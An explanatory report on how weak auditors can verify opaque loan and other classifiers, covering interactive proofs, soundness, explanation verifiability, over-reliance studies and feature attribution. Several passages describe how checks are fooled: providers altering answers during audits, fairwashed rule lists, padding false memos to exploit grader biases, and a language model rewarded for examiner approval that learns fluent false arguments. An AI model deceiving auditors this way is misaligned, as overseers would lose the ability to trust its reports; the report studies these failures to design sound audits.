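# How a weaker auditor can check the predictions of an opaque model

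## What it means for a weaker auditor to check a model

Banks, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models to score loan applicants, defendants and patients. Many of these models are opaque because an outsider can see their inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation or is not permitted to see it. The literature calls such a model a black box. An auditor is the person or program that checks the model, and the provider is the party that owns or runs it. The auditor usually has less skill, computing power, data or access than the provider. Work on explanation methods, auditing and interactive proofs (a branch of complexity theory about how a limited checker can question a powerful, untrusted party) offers several ways for the auditor to establish facts about the model despite these limits. How much the auditor can establish depends heavily on whether the provider is trying to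 cheat.

Suppose a regulator has to examine a classifier that a bank uses to approve or refuse personal loans based on thirty yes-or-no facts about each applicant. The regulator's staff could not have built the classifier, and they cannot read it because it combines several hundred decision trees and the vendor that sold it to the bank keeps the code secret. Last year 10,000 people applied, 5,000 from each of two groups, A and B. The classifier approved 3,000 people from group A and 2,250 from group B.

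The bank may know little more about a vendor's model than the regulator does. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US banking agencies issued together in April, warns that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology. When a reviewer cannot easily evaluate a model's theory, the agencies suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. The guidance sets no enforceable standard and does not cover generative AI.

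### Four ways to be weaker

An examiner may lack the skill to judge a loan decision even with the whole file, and faster computers would not fix that. It can help to split the argument for the decision into steps that the examiner can judge one at a time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows that this works only if the steps become easier by enough to make up for the extra chances of error. The examiner still needs some minimum skill. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questions another about its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the questioner's verdicts fell to roughly chance level because it lacked the knowledge to tell good replies from bad ones.

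Lack of computing power is a different problem. The examiner may know exactly what a violation looks like and still be unable to search for one, since thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion different applicants. Suppose the bank claims that changing only an applicant's age bracket never changes the classifier's decision. Anyone who has found a pair of applicants that disproves this can show it with two queries. Such a pair is a certificate, meaning evidence that is much easier to check than to find. The bank's claim that no such pair exists has no obvious proof nearly as short. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that the checker must need less computation than the party supplying the proof, since otherwise it could do the work itself.

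The auditor also needs labels. To check whether the classifier is right, it must know who repaid, and nobody knows that about people who never got a loan. To compare groups, it must know who belongs to which. The auditor can make the provider do most of the labelling and recheck a random part of it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyses this approach for claims about averages. If *g* is the margin between claims that the auditor should accept and claims that it should reject, the provider evaluates on the order of 1/*g*² records and the auditor rechecks on the order of 1/*g*. At a margin of 0.05, ignoring constants, the provider evaluates 400 records and the auditor rechecks 20. This saves the auditor only evaluation work. If the records have to come from the real population, it must still collect about 400 fresh ones.

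An auditor with skill, computers and labels may still see only approvals and refusals. The regulator can obtain a legal right to see scores or internal activations, or it can demand a commitment, a cryptographic record that ties the provider to one model without revealing it. More access is not always worth pursuing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that more access mattered most for catching doctored answers and rather little for estimating a difference between groups.

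### Three things to check

The regulator could check whether the classifier was right to refuse a particular applicant, or whether the reason in her refusal letter is the real one. It could also check a property of the classifier as a whole, such as how differently it treats the two groups.

A model's good track record is weaker evidence for a single prediction than it looks. Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct. The refused applicant is in the same position, with the added difficulty that the prediction about her is correct only if she would not have repaid.

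Reasons have their own standard, which in US lending is a legal one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules on credit notices, and under its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It is not enough for a reason to sound sensible, or for a language model's explanation to be convincing, because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, such an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

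A common property to check is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. With ŷ = 1 for an approval and *s* for the group, it is

$$\Delta = \left|\,P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)\,\right|.$$

The bank approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, so its gap is 0.15. That gap alone does not settle whether the bank broke the law. The CFPB will no longer use such statistical disparities to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued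 over the change in October.

A classifier can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose that 60% of group A and 45% of group B would repay, and that the classifier approves exactly those people. Every prediction is correct, but the gap between the groups' approval rates is still 0.15. A classifier that tosses a fair coin for each applicant has a gap near zero but misclassifies about half of them.

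Whether the stated reasons are true is a separate question from whether the predictions are right or whether there is a gap between groups. The classifier might be right that the refused applicant would have defaulted, even if her letter gives the reason as a short time at her address when the classifier actually reacted to her postcode. Or the letter might be accurate and the prediction wrong, because she would have repaid. And if the classifier does refuse people for short residence, and people in group B have moved more recently, every letter can be truthful without narrowing the gap.

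### Fixed and adversarial targets

A fixed target is a model that does not change or tailor its answers because someone is checking it. The regulator can measure the gap in such a model with ordinary statistics. If it submits 500 random applicants from each group, its estimate will be within about 0.06 of the true gap 95% of the time, and more queries will make the estimate more precise.

An adversarial target is a model or provider that chooses answers, explanations or evidence to pass the audit. Some guarantees protect against only some of this behavior. Couteau and colleagues allow the owner any amount of lying about the results, but they assume that the model is fixed before the audit and stays fixed. Their guarantee doesn't cover an owner who changes the model after learning the audit questions.

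The crudest way to cheat is to alter answers during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) defines the cheat's goal as a measured gap below the regulator's threshold when the true gap is above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the regulator submits its 1,000 applicants. An honest bank would report about 300 approvals in group A and 225 in group B. A dishonest bank could turn 50 of the group B refusals into approvals, report 275, and pass after changing only one answer in twenty. It would still use the original classifier on real applicants. Goyal and colleagues simulated a related trick, in which the provider reports the model's answer to some other, similar input. A detector that saw only the final yes or no did no better than chance at spotting the trick, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had.

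A bank can also choose how to explain its decisions without changing any of them, sometimes legally. The CFPB accepts several methods for picking out the reasons for a refusal. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed, another with the average among everyone who applied. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If people who barely passed averaged 30 for income and 25 for residence, residence is her worst factor. If all applicants averaged 45 and 28, income is her worst factor. A refusal letter could honestly give either reason, and the bank can pick the method that produces the one it prefers.

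Someone can also deliberately choose an explanation that makes a model look fairer than it is. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues trained an opaque model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then searched for short lists of readable rules that imitated the model while looking fairer. The best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of the people it had to account for. Its parity gap was 0.058, compared with the model's 0.13. An auditor who only read the list and confirmed the high agreement would have missed more than half of the model's gap. Auditors who run the explanation method themselves can still be misled. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes work in which SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for scoring how much each input feature contributed, returned fair-looking explanations of a model that discriminated.

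In the remaining case, nobody at the bank needs to intend any deceit. The bank might add a language model that writes a memo defending each refusal, and train it by rewarding memos that examiners sign off. Examiners often sign off true arguments, but they also sign off fluent false ones, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Training the model to make correct decisions would not automatically fix the memos, because a model can be correct without being checkable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls a model checkable if there is a verifier that the model can always convince of a correct answer and that no adversarial proof can convince of a wrong one. A model can be right every time and still fail this test, and a model that gets some problems wrong can still give sound, checkable proofs on others.

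### Completeness and soundness

In an interactive proof, a prover (here the bank) makes a claim and supports it, and a verifier (here the regulator) accepts or rejects it. Completeness is how often the verifier accepts a correct claim that is honestly supported. Soundness is how often it rejects a false claim, even when an adversary argues for it.

| The bank claims a gap of at most 0.05 | Regulator accepts | Regulator rejects |
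|---|---|---|
| The claim is true and the bank is honest | Correct result; its frequency is the completeness | False alarm |
| The claim is false and the bank may use any strategy | Successful deception | Correct result; its frequency against the best strategy is the soundness |

Formally, let *L* be the set of true claims, *x* a claim and *P* a prover. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, state the two conditions as

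$$\exists P\ \forall x \in L:\ \Pr[\text{accept}] \ge 1-\varepsilon_c, \qquad \forall P\ \forall x \notin L:\ \Pr[\text{accept}] \le \varepsilon_s,$$

with both error levels at most 1/3. The quantifiers over *P* matter most here. For completeness, it is enough that one good prover exists. For soundness, the bound has to hold against every prover, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

Completeness and soundness have to be judged together, because a verifier who accepts everything has perfect completeness and one who rejects everything has perfect soundness. If the verifier rejects a claim at its first failure, asking more questions improves soundness but reduces completeness. Suppose that, whatever happened in earlier rounds, a false claim survives each round of questioning at most half the time and a true claim survives 98% of the time. After ten rounds, at most about one in a thousand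 false claims is accepted, but about 18% of true claims are rejected.

Trying the check on ordinary cases and counting mistakes is a good way to estimate completeness, which concerns honest behaviour, but it can mislead badly about soundness. Suppose a program reviews 1,000 memos from honest loan officers, 100 of which contain a genuine error, and catches 95 of the 100. The five it missed were all unusually long. A bank that notices this can pad every false memo to that length, and the program will accept them all. The 5% error rate was accurate only for honest mistakes. Zhang and colleagues raise this as a practical worry about language models that grade other models' answers. These graders agree well with human preferences overall, but they favour some answers because of their length, because of their position or because the grader wrote them, and a prover could exploit any of these biases.

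Deliberate attacks are a better test, but although a successful attack proves a weakness, a failed one doesn't rule out that another strategy would work. Zhang and colleagues ran two stress tests in which they told a model to defend wrong answers, and the verifying model rejected most of the defences. This is mildly reassuring about provers that behave like the model they used for the attacks.

A bound that holds for every strategy the prover might use has to come from the design of the check. The simplest source is a random choice that the prover cannot predict or influence. Suppose the bank hands over 200 refusal letters and claims that each gives the true reason. Suppose also that the regulator can reliably test any single letter. If ten letters are false, 59 independent random draws will include at least one of them with about 95% probability, however persuasive the bank is. If only one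 is false, each draw has a 1/200 chance of finding it, and the regulator would do better to test all 200. Both figures assume that the bank cannot rewrite a letter after learning which ones the regulator drew.

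## Which explanations let a reviewer verify an answer

Drawing refusal letters at random helps the regulator only if it can tell which of them are true. Explanations are supposed to help with this. Much of the research on them has aimed at faithfulness, meaning that the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that when a person has to decide a single case, an explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that faithfulness matters much less.

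The argument covers one arrangement, in which an AI recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. The standard of success is complementary performance, which means the team does better than either the person or the AI would alone. This standard is demanding because someone who copies every answer from a stronger AI will improve on their own record but do no better than the AI alone.

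An explanation can let a reviewer verify an answer without being faithful to how the model reached it. For example, a model might find an answer by a crude shortcut and then produce a valid proof that misdescribes how it got there. A faithful explanation can also be of little use for verification. A printout of all the weights in a large linear model is a perfectly faithful account of its predictions, but hardly anyone could use it to check one.

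The format of an explanation doesn't determine whether a reader can verify the answer either. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighted text. In the first, an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted reference work that gives his birthplace, so the reader only has to check that sentence. In the second, an AI says a film review is favourable and highlights the praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may show exactly what influenced the model's answer, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check it.

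### Certificates

Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a route from the entrance to a particular exit, and draws the route. The drawing is a certificate for the claim, because a person can check it by following the line and looking for places where it crosses a wall. Checking takes time proportional to the line's length, whereas finding the route might mean exploring most of the dead ends.

Graph colouring shows a much bigger gap between finding and checking. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and the problem is to colour every point with one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Sixty points allow 3⁶⁰ colourings, or about 4 × 10²⁸. Good algorithms skip most of these, but hard graphs can still take them a very long time. If the graph has 150 lines, checking a proposed colouring takes 150 comparisons. (Mazes are easy for computers, so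 Fok and Weld's comparison between the two problems is really about how hard a maze is for a person.)

Few explanations are sound in the way that a line drawn through a maze is. If no route reaches the exit, nobody can draw a valid line to it, so the check works just as well when the AI or its owner is trying to deceive the person, as long as the person sees the real maze and follows the line carefully.

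But this certificate can prove only that a route exists. If the line runs through a wall, that route fails, though another may still exist, so the person knows not to rely on the AI's argument but doesn't yet know the answer. To prove that no route exists, the AI would have to trace something else, such as an unbroken stretch of wall that separates the entrance from the exit. Likewise, a failed colouring doesn't show whether the graph has a good one.

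A small change to the question can make the certificate useless. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which one is nearest. A line to one exit shows that a person can reach it, but not how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit.

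### What the certificate is worth

Suppose the AI solves 80% of mazes correctly, the person solves 90%, and the drawn path exposes every error the AI makes. The person follows each line, accepts the valid ones and solves the remaining mazes alone. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, the team's accuracy is

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98.$$

The AI is worse at mazes than the person, but it still removes four-fifths of the person's errors, and the person has to solve only one maze in five from scratch.

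The team's accuracy depends a lot on whether the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If the mazes the AI gets wrong are also harder for people, and the person solves only 70% of them, the team reaches 94%. In the worst case, all the person's errors fall on mazes the AI also gets wrong. The person then solves half of those, and the team scores 90%, which the person could have scored alone with more work.

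The team can beat the person working alone even if the checking is imperfect. If the person never rejects a valid line but notices only a share *d* of the bad ones, the team's accuracy is 0.8 + 0.18*d*, assuming independence. That is higher than the person's accuracy alone once *d* is above about 56%.

Without the line, the AI only names an exit. The person can accept the answer and be right 80% of the time, or solve the maze again and be right 90% of the time, but then the AI has contributed nothing. Accepting some answers at random and redoing the rest gives an accuracy between the two. To get above 90%, the person needs some information about which answers are doubtful.

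That information doesn't have to come from an explanation. Fok and Weld mention photographers who know that automatic exposure goes wrong on snow and override it there. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people classified photographs of birds after seeing an AI's prediction and, in some cases, a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of image. The AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. In an experiment of the same design on fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. So a team can have complementary performance without any certificate. Fok and Weld claim only that when an explanation makes the difference, it does so by enabling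 verification.

### The studies behind the thesis

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 entries from 25 papers. In 21 entries, the team showed no complementary performance, meaning it did not outperform both of its members, and the explanation did not enable verification. In five entries, the team showed complementary performance and the explanation enabled verification. The other three are unclear because the teams outperformed both members even without explanations.

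*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the five successes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion and half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The study measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

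The drawn path reduced over-reliance on large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference on small (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort the path saves. A small maze is so easy to solve that the path saves little, while on a large one checking the path takes far less effort than solving the maze from scratch.

A second study gave people the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"). On medium and large mazes, people over-relied on the AI more than they did with the drawn line, and an exploratory analysis found no difference from giving no explanation. In principle, the directions let a person verify the answer as well as the line does, but following them square by square is tedious. When 15 people instead saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall, they accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. Over-reliance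 also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to fifty cents.

An experiment by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, is on the other side and supplies two of the three unclear entries. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses its logical-reasoning part, in which online workers answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone in every condition, but explanations brought no detectable improvement. Explanations raised performance when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if they simply made people agree with the AI more often.

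The table is weaker evidence for the theory than its apparently perfect fit suggests. Fok and Weld built the theory to account for existing studies, and they judged which explanations enabled verification when the results were already known. The successes also differ from the failures in other ways. All five successes involve mazes or questions with a definite answer, while 17 of the 21 failures used scores or highlights for important features, often on tasks such as predicting reoffending or income. The table therefore can't separate the effect of verification from the effect of having an easier kind of question.

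The maze experiment also has limitations. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the drawn path raised accuracy on large mazes, in an exploratory comparison with people who saw only the AI's suggestion. The table lists this experiment as one where the team beat both the person and the AI, but the comparison doesn't establish that. They had first used questions about Wikipedia passages in which the AI highlighted its answer, but they stopped those studies early because the effects looked small, and switched to mazes. They think the passages were too easy to skim for the highlights to save much work. That is plausible and fits their theory, but it means they chose the maze task partly because it gave explanations a better chance to help.

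### Newer experiments on over-reliance

Later experiments offer a better test, because Fok and Weld could not have fitted their theory to them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a language model. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with a supporting explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

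| Shown with the answer | Agreement when the answer was right | Agreement when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources, which a reader can check, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. This is roughly what the verification theory predicts, although adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

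Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the claim was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. These checkable flaws helped, but most people still missed or ignored them. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

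The sources had a similar limit, because an auditor still has to check them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from differences between the two groups.

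In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who couldn't check the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an AI answer, and exactly half of these answers were right. People who saw only the answer correctly judged whether it was right 53.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 58.3% with an explanation in favor of the answer. It rose to 60.4% with arguments both for and against the answer, and also with the model's raw reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering.

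The two best conditions both reached 60.4% accuracy, but in different ways. The reported accuracy implies that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 55% with the trace, 58% with the one-sided argument and 47% with both sides. The trace helped people accept right answers but not reject wrong ones. With only 25 people in each condition, these differences could easily be chance. None of the explanations Palod and colleagues tested came close to a certificate in helping people verify answers.

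Two other studies suggest the same. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in which feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and a combination of the two all failed to improve reliance over advice alone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people reported relying less on the AI if they used the underlying evidence and more if they used its explanations. These are correlations, and people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to look for evidence.

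Some studies do find a benefit. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that explanations improved task performance. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), researchers replaced SHAP and LIME explanations with versions deliberately altered to help people rely on the AI more appropriately, and accuracy improved on three of four tasks. This supports Fok and Weld's view that explanations need not be faithful, but it is awkward for the theory because altered feature scores don't let anyone verify an answer. Explanations can apparently also improve decisions by steering people. Steering helps only if whoever does it has good intentions, so it is useless to an auditor who distrusts the provider.

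### What the meta-analyses add

In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The shortfall was 0.25 where the AI gave explanations and 0.21 where it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to which tasks people and AI do together and how they divide the work.

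That average is consistent with Fok and Weld's claim that most explanations don't help. It can't test their claim that verifiable explanations do, because the review recorded only whether an explanation was present. If verifiable explanations are rare, they could help a lot without raising the average much. The review also found a strong pattern unrelated to explanations. Teams outperformed their better member by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

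The same three researchers now run an automated review that updates as new studies appear. The October 2026 version, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This time explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the paper reports no such link when teams are compared with the better of the two.

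Blind trust could produce this combination. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%. Someone who defers to the AI on a random half of the cases scores 80%. If an explanation persuades them to defer every time, their score rises to 90%, but they don't catch any of the AI's errors, so the team can't exceed 90% this way. The link could also have other causes, since the analysis was exploratory and studies with explanations may differ from the rest in many ways.

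The newer studies provide good evidence that fluent or feature-based explanations often increase agreement without improving judgement. The evidence that verifiable explanations produce complementary performance is weaker, and comes mainly from five retrospective entries and the Kim experiment, where sources reduced over-reliance but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

### Loans, and questions about the model itself

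The theory is discouraging for the loan regulator because Fok and Weld class loan decisions as judgemental tasks, which may have no answer that one person can demonstrate to another. If two applicants have identical files but one repays and the other defaults, no explanation drawn from the files could have verified both outcomes in advance. The bank can still supply certificates for parts of its case. If it claims that an applicant's stated income contradicts her payslip, it can point to the payslip, and an examiner can compare the two figures in seconds. The comparison can verify the contradiction, but not whether she would have repaid.

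Fok and Weld also restrict their thesis to decisions about individual cases. They exclude debugging and model audit, where faithfulness matters because a person wants to know how the model behaves and whether it will keep working on new inputs. If a faithful explanation of a model's lung cancer diagnosis highlights a mark outside the lung, the diagnosis may still be correct, but a developer has learned that the model is using something it shouldn't.

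A refusal letter also has to be faithful, that is, it has to give the classifier's real reason. If the letter cites three missed payments and includes the statements that prove them, an examiner can verify that the payments were missed without learning whether they contributed to the refusal.

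## What feature attributions reveal about a fixed model

Auditors usually look for an opaque classifier's real reason for a prediction by computing a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to that prediction. Suppose for now that the loan classifier is fixed, and that the regulator can query it freely and computes the attributions itself, so nobody can doctor the scores. Even then, a regulator using some of the most popular attributions may do no better than guessing on a question as simple as whether a higher income would have helped the applicant.

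### How four methods produce their scores

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the model's output *f* as one input changes and the others stay the same:

$$\text{gradient}_j(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although *x* is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. The problem is worse for decision trees, because their output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries. The gradient is therefore no use for the bank's classifier.

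Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. It compares the input with a baseline *x*′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

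In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is a half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1.

LIME needs no gradients, only queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to make many altered copies *z* of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and to query the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to the answers by minimising

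$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right).$$

Here *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, so closer copies count for more, and Ω penalises long explanations. The coefficients of *g* are the scores. With 5,000 copies, a laptop could explain one prediction made by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is far from linear even near the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

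SHAP comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In Lundberg and Lee (2017), *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the features are the team and the prediction is what they divide. With *p* features, the score of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

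*v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in a baseline population. (Most software uses this definition. Another lets the rest vary only as they do among people who share the applicant's values for the features in *S*.) The formula is equivalent to fixing the applicant's features one at a time, measuring how much the average output changes at each step, and averaging each feature's change over every possible order.

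Suppose a small lender scores applicants on two facts, and the four combinations are equally common.

| | Has business accounts | No business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Employee | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The average score is 0.575, and a self-employed applicant with business accounts scores 0.7. Fixing her self-employment first changes the average to 0.4, and then adding her accounts changes it to 0.7. Fixing her accounts first changes it to 0.65, and then adding her self-employment changes it to 0.7. Self-employment therefore contributes −0.175 in one order and +0.05 in the other, and its SHAP score is the average of the two, −0.0625. The same calculation gives her accounts a score of +0.1875.

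Her score would fall from 0.7 to 0.6 if she became an employee and nothing else changed, even though the negative SHAP score makes self-employment seem to be holding her back. The SHAP score is calculated correctly, but it averages over cases that include self-employed people without accounts, who score very badly, and she has an account.

### Why the baseline matters

The sign of a SHAP score can depend on the baseline population. Self-employment gets −0.35 if the lender compares the applicant with employees who have no business accounts, but +0.1 if it compares her with employees who have them. The second score equals the effect of changing only her employment status.

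The baseline can also change which reason ranks first. On a scorecard that adds up points, a factor's SHAP score is the applicant's points for that factor minus the baseline population's average. The comparisons that the CFPB accepts for refusal letters include one with everyone who applied and one with people who barely passed. These two amount to SHAP with different baselines, which is why they gave the refused applicant different worst factors.

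In some fields, a neutral baseline is hard to find. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) deals with medical data and favours a counterfactual baseline, meaning a similar input that the model would classify differently. If the model's slope is limited and doesn't change too abruptly, a baseline closer to the ideal counterfactual has a tighter upper bound on the error in its Integrated Gradients scores. This is a reason to prefer such baselines, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller error in a given case.

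### The sum rule and linearity

SHAP scores always add up to the prediction minus the baseline average:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_j(x) = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

For the self-employed applicant, the attributions sum to −0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.125, which equals the model's output minus its average output, 0.7 − 0.575. An attribution that obeys this sum rule is additive. Integrated Gradients is also additive, but it uses the output at the baseline input instead of the average. The gradient is not additive, and LIME generally isn't either. Many papers call this property completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a check.

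SHAP and Integrated Gradients are also linear. If a bank combines two models as *a*·*f*₁ + *b*·*f*₂, each feature's score in the combined model is *a* times its score in *f*₁ plus *b* times its score in *f*₂.

Rules like these are the main theoretical argument for both methods. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy the sum rule, give missing features no score, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Sundararajan and colleagues made similar uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved four alternative uniqueness results in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

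But these results single out a method only after someone has chosen the rules, and the rules may not fit what the auditor wants to know. Two methods can both obey the sum rule and linearity and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each a half. The scores of 1 and 0 fit the fact that a small change to the second input would not affect the output. But cutting that input from 3 to 0.5 would halve the output, which suggests that it deserves some credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice of method somewhat subjective.

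### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what anyone can infer about a model from an attribution that is both additive and linear. They treat the inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls with income near the applicant's present income. It sees the prediction's attribution scores and answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "rises", taken for whichever rising model is hardest to get right. Its specificity is the same thing for falling models. The theorem is that, whatever rule the regulator uses to read the scores,

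$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignored the scores and answered "rises" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so by this measure the scores are no more useful than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the question is local compared with the baseline, meaning that it concerns the model's behaviour in some region around the input and that part of the baseline population lies outside that region. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough that, even when a model's behaviour inside the region is known, many different behaviours outside it remain possible. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily meet this second condition.

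The idea of the proof is to find two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same score. Suppose the models take one input and the applicant is at *x* = 1. The question concerns the region from 0.5 to 1.5, and the baseline population is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Inside the region, one model rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the other falls steadily from 1 to 0, so both output 0.5 at *x* = 1 and average 0.5 across the region. Outside the region they can do anything, so let both average 0.1 there, though each may need a steep drop just past the edge. Both models then have an overall average of 0.3, and by the sum rule both get a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

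A regulator that sees a score of 0.2 cannot tell the rising model from the falling one. If it answers "rises" with probability *q*, it is right about the rising model with probability *q* and about the falling model with probability 1 − *q*. Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases, so they can't be higher than these two probabilities, and their sum can't exceed 1.

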